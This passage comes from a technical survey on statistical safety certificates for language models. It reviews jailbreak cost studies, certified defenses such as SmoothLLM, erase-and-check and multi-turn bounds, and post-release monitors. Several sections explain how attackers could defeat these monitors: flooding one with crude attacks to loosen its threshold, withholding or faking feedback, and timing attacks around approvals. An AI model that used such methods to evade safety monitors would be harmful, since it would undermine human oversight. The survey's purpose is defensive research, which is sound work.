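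These results are consistent with a correct certificate, because the same system can have a 1% risk under one query distribution and a 95% risk under another. The study tested defenses rather than certificates, and its success rates describe what an attacker achieves after a long search, so they can't be compared with the chance that a single query works. The rates also don't measure how many real attackers would make the effort, and 12 broken defenses don't prove that the next one will fail. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

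A tester can include tuned attacks in a certificate by treating one complete search as a single draw, as with a series of repeated tries. The upper limit then applies only to that search and does not cover an attacker who finds a better search.

### The cost of finding an attack

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured how much it costs in dollars to defeat the defenses of four leading models. To do this, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which have more than 100 million valid combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

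| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert used the same building blocks as the random search, but 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An upper limit from the random test would have been correct for random combinations but far too low for an experienced attacker.

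The cost of finding a jailbreak is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts needed to check a combination, times the number of combinations an attacker tries before one works. The dollar amount depends on how it is calculated. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24. A more detailed model, in which the attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100, gives $206. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

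For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the cost is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of all combinations do, and a random search would need at least 330 of them on average. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into $14,200 and describe it as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. But the calculation gives a lower limit only on the average cost. At a rate of 0.3%, about one in ten attackers would find a working combination within the first 35, and some 300,000 combinations would work.

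The $14,200 figure is the same for both models in all five areas, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of either model. The automated judge also missed 24% of real successes in a check against human labels. At that error rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% mark.

The test also left out attacks that repeatedly query the live model to find weaknesses, as the automated attacks in the study of 12 defenses did. The limit therefore covers only attackers who combine known techniques without adapting them to the target. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the two stronger models' results are "not a certificate of safety."

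Low attack costs are more reliable than high ones, for the same reason that lower bounds on risk generalize better than upper bounds. Someone has already found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, and later discoveries can't raise the cost of the cheapest attack on that version. But a new idea could lower the $14,000 figure at any time.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that models with similar attack success rates for a fixed number of queries can differ greatly in how much computation an attacker needs. Larger models made computation-heavy optimization attacks much harder but gave little protection against ready-made templates, which require little computation. Attackers could also avoid part of the computation by developing an attack on one model and transferring it to a larger one. Within a single model, the computation needed varied up to fivefold between types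 of harm, so an average can hide a type that is much easier to cause. All of these figures are for the first attacker to find a jailbreak, and anyone who copies it after publication needs almost no computation.

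## Certificates that cover a defined set of attacks

Nobody can sample an attack that doesn't exist yet, but a tester can sometimes prove a bound for a whole set of attacks, including ones that nobody has tried. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set and $p_a$ the failure rate when the attacker uses attack $a$. The certificate then states that

$$p_a \le U \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{C}.$$

The bound holds even if the attacker studies the system and then chooses any attack in $\mathcal{C}$, because it already allows for the worst choice. The distance-based bounds also cover a set, the query distributions close to $D$, but an attacker can easily leave it. A set of attacks is more useful if new strategies are likely to fall inside it, and if people can tell whether a strategy does so without first running it.

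### Voting on altered copies

GCG, an automated jailbreak from 2023, appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defense exploits this:

1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
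2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge mark each response as safe or harmful.
3. If more than half of the responses are harmful, return a harmful one. Otherwise return a safe one.

Let $s$ be the chance that the model responds safely to one altered copy. The alterations are independent and a tie counts as safe, so the chance that the defense returns a safe response is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} s^t (1-s)^{N-t}.$$

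| Chance that one altered copy is safe | Vote of 10 copies | Vote of 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 4.8% |

The vote amplifies whichever result is more common. An attack that depends on exact nonsense characters usually fails on an altered copy, so the vote stops it almost every time. A persuasive story, however, keeps its meaning when a few letters change. If such an attack leaves only 30% of altered copies safe, a vote of ten copies is half as likely to produce a safe response as a single copy, and adding more copies lowers that chance further.

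To calculate $s$, Robey and colleagues make what they call a simplifying assumption, that the attack string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least $k$ characters of the string change. Then $s$ is the chance that the random alterations change at least $k$ of those characters. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defense alters 24. On average, ten alterations land in the string. If $k$ is 6, $s$ is about 98%, and a vote of ten is practically certain to succeed.

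The certificate thus covers attacks that add a $k$-unstable string to a request. Whether an attack belongs to this set depends on how alterations affect it, not on what it looks like. Checking a new attack therefore requires running altered copies of it, and anyone able to do that could measure directly how often the defense stops it.

In experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on the open model Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes fluent, persuasive prompts. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested publicly circulated jailbreaks in ordinary language on six open models and found that SmoothLLM did not lower the jailbreaks' average success rate. The defense can also reduce accuracy in ordinary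 use. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

Even GCG's strings do not fit the assumption exactly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of GCG and PAIR on two small open models falls as more characters change. The decline was gradual, and the rate leveled off above zero instead of reaching it. They therefore allow exceptions. A string is "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable" if the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. This gives

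$$s \ge (1-\varepsilon) \times \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes land in the string}).$$

In their worked example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5%. The fitted curve for the success rate after $k$ changes is $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which first drops below 5% at $k = 6$. With the 240-character prompt above, $s$ is at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or 92.9%. By the formula, two copies would give a safe response 99.5% of the time, and the ten copies that Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest would do so more than 99.99% of the time. The curve never falls below 1.3%, so no number of changes would justify an $\varepsilon$ of 1%.

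These percentages are too optimistic if some attack strings survive alteration better than others. The fitted curve is an average over many strings, but the voting formula must be applied to each string's own value. Suppose one string in 20 survives any alteration and the other 19 never survive six changes. The average $\varepsilon$ is 5%, as required, but the vote always fails against the robust string. Voting therefore stops about 95% of attacks rather than 99.99%, and an attacker who finds the robust string can keep using it.

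The relaxed certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defense. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or models, and note that PAIR would need a higher $k$ than GCG. A new strategy therefore needs its own measurements before the certificate can apply to it.

### Limiting the number of changed words

A set defined only by the text of an attack is easier to check. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover every version of a prompt in which an attacker has replaced up to $R$ tokens of the user's text. The defense repeatedly hides most of this text at random, has the model judge each remaining sample, and takes a vote. The attacker cannot affect the vote of a sample that contains none of the replaced tokens.

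Suppose the text has 100 tokens and each sample shows 20. If the attacker replaces three tokens, 50.8% of the samples contain none of them. So if the model refused every sample of the original text, refusals are still the majority. With four replaced tokens, the share falls to 40.3% and the guarantee no longer holds. Showing only five tokens per sample would raise the limit to 12 replacements, but the model would then have to recognize a harmful request from a twentieth of its text. Cheng and colleagues train the model on such fragments to make this easier.

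The condition printed in the paper is too lenient. It would certify a prompt when 95% of the votes are for refusal and 90% of the samples contain a replaced token, even though the attacker could flip most of the votes. A safe condition requires the refusal share minus the share of samples that contain a replaced token to exceed one half.

Even with that correction, the set of covered attacks is small. The proof compares two texts position by position, so inserting one word near the start can count as replacing nearly every token after it. The replacements in a new attack can be counted without running it, but most new strategies will exceed the limit because they rewrite the request or surround it with other text.

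### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Many attacks leave the harmful request intact and add something to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover all such additions up to a fixed length, with a method called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or harmless. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

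1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the filter flags a harmful request and an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens after it, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it and the method blocks the prompt. This holds regardless of how fragile the attack is or how the attacker found it. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{89}$ possible additions of 20 tokens. The method covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter, even if the attacker chooses a different one for every request.

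Covering additions elsewhere in the prompt requires more checks. For a 50-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens, the filter has to check as many as 811 versions if the attacker can add a single block anywhere, and about 114 trillion if the attacker can scatter the tokens. More checks also create more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method correctly allowed 97% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when it had to check for blocks anywhere in the prompt.

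The guarantee is no stronger than the filter's performance on plain harmful requests, which testers still have to measure on a sample. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Kumar and colleagues estimated this figure by drawing from those requests 60,000 times, which averages out the randomness in Llama 2's answers but provides no information about other requests. A smaller filter, which they trained on part of AdvBench, flagged all 120 requests set aside for testing. If these are independent draws, the filter's miss rate is below 2.5% with 95% one-sided confidence, but only for requests like those in AdvBench. The certificate therefore covers any addition of the permitted length, but only when the requests follow the tested distribution.

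Kumar and colleagues call for defenses whose guarantees hold against unseen attacks, and their own guarantee does hold for unseen attacks within its defined set. It covers a new program that finds 20-token suffixes as soon as someone releases it. People can check whether it covers any other strategy by removing the added text and seeing whether a plain request remains. A Welsh translation and a role-play that spreads the request across a long story both fail this check, because deleting text from them never leaves a request that the filter is known to flag. Pratap and colleagues found that erase-and-check made almost no difference to the average success of jailbreaks in ordinary language, however much text it erased.

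### The worst setting of a known attack

Another way to define the set is by the program that produces the attacks. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers. The attacks make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. Each attack program has settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and the certificate has to hold for every setting on a fixed list.

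For each setting, the tester runs the attack on a random sample of images and counts how many the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. From this count, the tester computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting's true success rate is above a limit, such as 10%. A small p-value is evidence that the rate is below the limit. The tester declares the classifier safe only if every setting's p-value is at most 5%. With a 10% limit and 1,000 images, as in the PROSAC experiments, the classifier passes only if no setting fools it on more than about 80 images.

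The list of settings needs no Bonferroni correction, unlike the list of candidate prompts for a guardrail, because every setting has to pass. If one setting's true success rate is above 10%, a false certificate is issued only if that setting passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time however long the list is.

Running every setting can take a lot of computation, so PROSAC uses a search algorithm that concentrates on the most dangerous ones. Because the search might miss the worst setting, the theorem requires a stricter cutoff than 5%. How much stricter depends on how smoothly the p-value varies between settings, which the tester has to assume.

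The certificate covers an attacker who chooses any one setting, but not one who tries several on the same image. Suppose each of ten settings fools the classifier on a different 5% of images. Every setting is within a 10% limit, but an attacker who tries all ten on every image succeeds on half of them. To cover this attacker, the tester would have to count the ten tries on one image as a single draw, as with repeated attacks on a guardrail.

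The attack program and the largest permitted change to the image also stay fixed. Feng and colleagues explain that nobody could control the risk if the attacker could make changes of any size. They tested four programs and found that those with access to the classifier's internals did more damage, even with smaller changes. A certificate for one program is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another. Users can easily check in advance whether a certificate covers a new strategy, but it never covers one that uses a different program.

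### Known sources in unknown proportions

A tester who has samples from several kinds of attack may not know which kind will be most common after release. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) addresses this problem for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one. Yang and Jin use the usual conformal method to compute a separate set from the data for each source, such as one kind of attack, and then take the union of these sets. Because the union contains every separate set, it includes the right answer with at least the target probability, whichever source the new example comes from.

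For a monitor like Conf-Guard, the equivalent is to set a threshold for each source and use the strictest. Suppose a developer has samples of automated attacks and of attacks by human red-teamers, and wants to stop 90% of attacks in time. In the hypothetical figures below, the developer either calibrates on a pooled sample that is 80% automated or uses the stricter of two separate thresholds.

| Threshold | Automated attacks stopped | Human attacks stopped | Overall, 80% automated | Overall, 80% human |
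|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the pooled sample | 94% | 74% | 90% | 78% |
| Stricter of the two | 97% | 90% | 96% | 91% |

The pooled threshold meets the target only while the proportions stay the same. The stricter one meets it for any proportions, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each source. If $c_j$ is the share of attacks from source $j$ that the monitor stops, and $\pi_j$ is that source's share of all attacks, then

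$$\sum_j \pi_j c_j \ge \min_j c_j \ge 90\%.$$

The same reasoning applies to Clopper–Pearson limits. If a system fails on none of 300 automated attacks and three of 300 human ones, its one-sided 95% upper limits are 1.0% and 2.6%. The failure rate for any mixture of the two sources is at most 2.6%, still with 95% confidence. As with PROSAC, no correction for the number of sources is needed, because the largest limit can be too low only if the limit for the riskiest source is too low.

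This protection leads the developer to interrupt more harmless conversations, and each additional source can only make the threshold stricter. Much of Yang and Jin's work is about reducing this side effect. They show how to learn a score that, with enough data, makes the combined set about as small as the guarantee permits.

The method does not require knowing the proportions, but attacks from each source must still follow the same distribution as that source's sample. Three common kinds of attack break this condition. An attacker may use a source that is not on the list, like the strategies held out when Conf-Guard was calibrated. An attacker may also find one conversation that works and repeat it, which changes the distribution within a source. Or an attacker may combine two known strategies in one prompt, for example by translating a role-play into another language. Yang and Jin's mixtures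 draw each attack from a single source, so this hybrid counts as a new source, and it may succeed even if the system resists each strategy on its own.

Someone who invents a strategy can usually tell that it is not on the certificate's list of attacks. But the operator sees only the prompts, and detectors like Persist-3 often miss a new source.

### Bounds for whole conversations

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check protect one prompt at a time, but many attacks take several turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a framework, MTCR, to extend such guarantees to conversations. In each turn, the attacker can make up to a fixed number of character edits to a reference message, five in the main experiments, and can choose them after seeing the conversation so far.

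If the model stays safe with probability at least $r$ in every turn, whatever the attacker does within these limits, it stays safe for $m$ turns with probability at least $r^m$. With $r = 95\%$, this bound is about 60% for 10 turns and 36% for 20. MTCR is designed to improve on it by making two assumptions about how conversations develop.

The first is that conversations fall into a few groups, called modes, which the method finds by clustering their numerical representations. MTCR bounds the risk of staying within a mode separately from the risk of moving between modes, then finds the worst route an attacker could take. In one example, the model is safe with probability 98% in each turn within a mode and 70% in each move between modes. For 20 turns with three moves, the bound on the probability of staying safe throughout is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3$, or 24%. Liu and colleagues compare this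 with the 12% from the simple bound with $r = 90\%$.

That comparison contradicts their definitions, because a move between modes is also a turn and cannot be less safe than the worst turn. If moves are safe only 70% of the time, $r$ is at most 70% and the simple bound is at most 0.08%. The 24% figure also depends on the attacker making only three moves. If the attacker can change modes every turn, the bound for modes also falls to 0.08%.

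The modes must also cover every safe state a conversation can reach. Liu and colleagues find the modes by clustering 500 safe conversations. They set each mode's boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from its center, which can leave out up to a tenth of even those conversations. They acknowledge that the modes may not cover the regions attackers explore.

The second assumption, called safety persistence, is that from any safe state, and against any permitted attacker, the next state will be safe and will keep at least a given share of the current distance from becoming unsafe, with probability at least $\beta$. The model then stays safe for $m$ turns with probability at least $\beta^m$. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement on $r^m$ when $\beta$ is larger than $r$. But persistence requires the next state to be safe and to meet a further condition, so the true $\beta$ can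 never exceed the true $r$. They put $\beta$ at 79% and $r$ at 78% for Llama 2, but a gain like this can come only from how they estimated the two numbers.

They estimated $\beta$ from 100 sampled state-message pairs in each mode. Such a sample can bound the average rate at which persistence fails, but the definition requires persistence in every safe state and against every permitted attacker. The sample could easily miss a rare state in which the model is weak.

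The resulting guarantees are loose even at face value. Llama 2's certified chance of staying safe is at least 36% over five turns and at least 2% over 20, so the model could fail in 98% of 20-turn conversations without violating the bound. For GPT-4o, the certified minimums are 55% over five turns and 32% over ten.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks modeled on Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. Llama 2 stayed safe in 55% of five-turn conversations and 22% of 20-turn ones, both above the certified figures. The test attacks followed fixed templates, which the researchers describe as weaker than the original, so the results are weak support for a bound that has to hold against the worst permitted attacker.

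The formal guarantee applies to reference messages with a few characters changed, so it does not extend to new ways of steering a conversation, which use different messages. Anyone can check in advance whether a message is close enough to a reference message by counting the edits. The persistence condition is much harder to check because it concerns every safe state the conversation could reach, and testers can sample only some of them.

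## Keeping a bound valid after release

Any certificate computed before release depends on the assumption that later queries follow $D$, stay close to it, or belong to a defined set of attacks. An operator who keeps judging the system's responses after release can replace part of that assumption with observation. The operator then needs a steady supply of verdicts on live responses, and attackers can delay, withhold or corrupt those verdicts.

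### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that tightens the threshold after an error and loosens it after a success. It keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and sets the threshold at step $t$ as if $\alpha_t$ were the target error rate. It then updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

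Here $\alpha$ is the real target, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and the step size $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method reacts.

Suppose a jailbreak monitor like Conf-Guard should miss at most 10% of attacks, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Each missed attack makes the monitor stricter by lowering the working level by 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, while each stopped attack makes it more lenient by raising the level by 0.5 points.

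| Attack | Working level before | Result | Working level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | missed | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | missed | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | missed | −3.5% |
| 4 | −3.5% | stopped | −3.0% |

When the level is below zero, the monitor halts every conversation, so it cannot miss an attack. Each miss takes nine stopped attacks to offset, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

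$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

In the example, the level cannot fall below −4.5%, because no miss can occur once it is negative. So the number of misses is at most a tenth of the number of attacks plus 2.9, which allows at most 102 misses in the first 1,000 attacks. This limit holds for any sequence of attacks, even one designed by someone who knows the rule.

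The guarantee covers only the average over time, so it gives no protection at any particular moment. An attacker could first send 180 crude attacks that the monitor stops. That would raise the working level to 100%, where the monitor stops almost nothing, and the attacker could then get 23 attacks through in a row. The miss rate over all 203 attacks would be 11%, which the guarantee allows.

An attacker can also shut the service down. After three misses the monitor halts every conversation, and if only attacks update the level, it keeps halting them until more attacks arrive. A smaller step size $\gamma$ makes a shutdown harder to cause but slows the response to a real attack. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, an attacker could get 12 attacks in a row through from the start.

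*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the gap between the working level and the ideal level over shorter periods. A similar earlier bound required a known amount of shift, a particular model of how the data are generated and a fixed predictor. The newer bound requires none of these, but it assumes that the distribution of scores is reasonably smooth.

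### Bounds that allow constant checking

A Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. An operator who recomputes it after every response and acts on the first good result will be wrong more often than the stated 5%, because each check is another chance for a good result to appear by luck. An anytime-valid bound holds at all checks simultaneously with the stated confidence.

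The usual way to construct one is a betting game. To show that a system fails less than 10% of the time, the operator bets against the claim that every response has at least a 10% chance of failing. The operator starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after each response:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left[1 - \lambda\,(\text{fail}_t - 0.1)\right],$$

where $\text{fail}_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a good response multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance of failure is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, which is 1. If the chance is higher, the capital shrinks on average.

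A supermartingale is a process that never grows on average, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the capital reaches 20, the operator can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how often they checked.

With this bet, 62 good responses in a row are enough, and each failure adds about 12 to the number required. Raising $\lambda$ to its maximum of 1/0.9 reduces the 62 to 29, the same as for an ordinary one-sided test, but a single failure then reduces the capital to zero.

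The responses need not be independent, and the queries may change over time. But a capital of 20 refutes only the claim that every response so far had at least a 10% chance of failing. It bounds the risk from later queries only if the failure rate does not rise.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use this betting game for specialist models inside a single organization. Their example is a hospital's question-answering model, whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail. The model answers each question five times, and disagreement among the answers is used as an uncertainty score. The method runs a separate bet on each of 15 possible cutoffs for this score and splits the permitted error among them. It releases answers under the most permissive cutoff that has passed, or withholds everything if none has. An automatic judge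 scores every answer, including those withheld.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on medical and grade-school math questions in 16 settings, each with ten streams. In most settings, the questions came in an order that was difficult for the method, such as easy ones before hard ones. A setting counted as a violation if the running failure rate among released answers exceeded the limit in any stream.

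| Method | Settings violated | Settings with nothing released | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Standard conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
| Releasing every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

Conformal Selective Acting had no violations, but it never released an answer in nine of the 16 settings. Eight of the 16 combined a budget of 5% or 10% with medical questions that the model got wrong 31.5% of the time. The method also released nothing at those budgets when the questions came in random order, so these eight settings probably account for most of the nine.

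Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only a long-run average, so its 15 violations are less serious than they look. The theorem for Conformal Selective Acting also allows the running failure rate to exceed the budget, by a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. In a separate test on a math model that kept training during use, the running rate peaked at 57.7% against a budget of 40%. Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because the excess was within the margin.

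Reordered benchmark questions are also a poor substitute for attackers. Three of the 16 settings used random order, and the others rearranged a fixed pool of questions not written to defeat the system. An attacker can write new questions and send only the ones that cause failures.

The guarantee also assumes that a cutoff remains safe once it has been approved. The basic version never withdraws approval, even after a long run of failures. If the judge is fast enough to check each answer before release, the operator can withhold the failures and does not need the method. The method is useful when verdicts arrive after release, but that delay also gives an attacker time to do harm.

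### The feasibility floor

Some refusals are unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of answers that any method must withhold to meet a target. Let $\mu$ be the failure rate if the system released everything, $\alpha$ the highest acceptable failure rate among released answers, and $r$ the share released. The released answers contain failures amounting to at most $\alpha r$ of all queries, and the withheld ones at most $1-r$. Hence

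$$\mu \le \alpha r + (1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-r \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In one of Kotte's examples, the task is to find names in news articles and the target error rate is 10%. A model with 72 billion parameters has an error rate of 24% and must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet the target. A model with 3 billion parameters has an error rate of 42% and must withhold at least 35.6%.

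A system can withhold as little as the floor only if its score ranks answers almost perfectly by risk, so real systems have to withhold more. For the medical questions in Khosravi and Huo's tests, the floor at a 10% budget is 24%, but Conformal Selective Acting withheld every answer because the score was limited and the method is conservative.

Against a successful attacker, the system must withhold nearly all of its answers to meet its risk target, however it adjusts the threshold. For example, if an attack works 95% of the time and the target is 5%, the system must withhold at least 94.7% of its answers to that attacker.

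Kotte also compared a fixed threshold with an adaptive one under changing conditions, using open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the first test, Kotte imitated gradual drift by calibrating on the earlier part of each dataset and testing on the later part. The fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, and the adaptive one missed it in 1.

The second test switched to new datasets, for example from news articles to social media posts. Both methods missed the 10% error target in 14 of 16 runs, and the runs that met it withheld nearly every answer. With no answers withheld, error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least 33% of answers at the lowest error rate and 82% at the highest.

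The adaptive results need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, the update rule printed in the paper makes release easier after an error, whereas Gibbs and Candès' rule makes it harder. If the experiments used the printed rule, they provide little evidence for or against adaptive conformal inference. The floor and the results for fixed thresholds are unaffected. Second, the rule counts a withheld answer as a success. If a system releases 20% of its answers and half of those fail, the failure rate over all queries is 10%, which meets the target exactly despite the high failure rate among the answers users receive.

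### Detecting a change without verdicts

Verdicts on live traffic rarely arrive in real time, so an operator may have to look for changes in the queries themselves. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) looks for these changes in the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts. Its detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the last 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold set on streams without a change.

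Each of 800 tests used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, mostly harmful. In 694 tests (87%), the detector caught the change and raised no alarm on a parallel stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Across both window sizes, the average delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

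Between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with a million queries a day could expect roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. In one experiment with more varied ordinary traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated the detector. A detector based on betting had false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams, but it caught only 57% to 77% of changes for the two larger classifiers.

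A sudden, complete switch is the easiest change to detect. If attacks make up only 1% of traffic, a window of 100 prompts contains about one, which can move the distance by at most 0.01. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19 about 5% of the time, so the attack can't be distinguished from chance variation. To detect a gap of 0.01, the operator would need about 37,000 queries in each of the window and the reference sample, and by then about 370 attacks would have arrived.

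An alarm also doesn't show that failures have increased, since new customers can change the scores as much as new attackers can. Leong tried to correct the classifiers' thresholds after an alarm by reweighting old examples, but the method failed for three of the four classifiers because the old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the minimum weight. Simplifying the data before estimating the weights helped on the one kind of change where Leong measured its effect, but no theorem guarantees the result.

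### Attackers and feedback

A successful attacker has no reason to report the success. If the operator counts unreported attacks as stopped, adaptive conformal inference makes the monitor more lenient after each success. False reports make the monitor stricter, and someone who flags enough harmless answers as harmful can make it halt everything.

Attackers can also exploit the kinds of failure a judge misses. If the judge misses half of all failures, a cutoff with an 18% failure rate can appear to have a 9% rate and pass a test against a 10% budget, however many verdicts the operator collects.

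If human reviewers take a week to judge a conversation, an attacker can repeat a working attack all week before any method that relies on verdicts reacts. Checking only a random sample of answers takes less work, but it also slows these methods. When Khosravi and Huo had the judge score one answer in ten, the first cutoff passed after an average of 705 answers instead of 70. The running failure rate also exceeded the limit in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 when the judge scored every answer.

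Many operators judge only the answers they release. Kotte proves that an attacker can then defeat any guarantee on the running failure rate by making the first released answer a failure. To prevent this, Kotte judges withheld answers as well. A monitor built this way had no violations on the 16 transfers to new datasets and released 65% to 97% of answers on easier streams.

But the attack in this proof works just as well when the operator judges every answer, including the withheld ones. The system has to decide whether to release an answer before it knows the verdict, so an attacker who can change the queries at will can wait for the first release and make that answer fail. The operator learns more about past queries from verdicts on withheld answers, but those verdicts cannot limit what the attacker sends next.

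### When a certificate should expire

A certificate should lapse as soon as the operator changes the judge or any part of the system, including its prompt, filters and settings. If a working attack from outside $D$ becomes known, the bound for $D$ is still correct, but the operator should stop citing that bound as evidence of security until a new test includes the attack. A shift alarm is a weaker reason to withdraw a certificate, since many alarms are false. A sensible response is to judge a fresh sample of live traffic and recertify if the failure rate has risen or the mix of queries has moved beyond the certificate's stated margin.

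If attackers draw their queries from $D$, a certificate can expire after a set number of queries instead of on a set date. If the certified limit is 0.01% per query and the operator accepts a 5% chance of at least one success, the certificate covers 500 queries from all attackers combined. On a busy service, attackers could reach that total in less than a day.

One version of Khosravi and Huo's method withdraws every approved cutoff on a fixed schedule and restarts the bets. They suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 answers under moderate change, and every 200 to 500 if the operator updates the model aggressively. They also recommend restarting early if the score's prediction error stays more than 20% above its initial level. Regaining approval takes about 100 to 400 answers, so on the faster schedule the system could withhold every answer for between a fifth of the time and all of it.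 An attacker who knows the schedule can also attack just after an approval, because only an early restart withdraws the cutoff before the period ends.

Repeated certification also raises the chance of at least one error, because each new certificate could be wrong. Khosravi and Huo's restarts keep that chance below 5% over an unlimited series by allotting the $j$-th period a share $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the 5%. The first certificate then has an error allowance of 3.0% and the tenth 0.03%. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the tenth certificate needs 806 runs without a failure, compared with 299 for a single certificate at 95% one-sided confidence.

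Each certificate also needs newly drawn queries, because developers may have used the failures in the last sample to repair the system.
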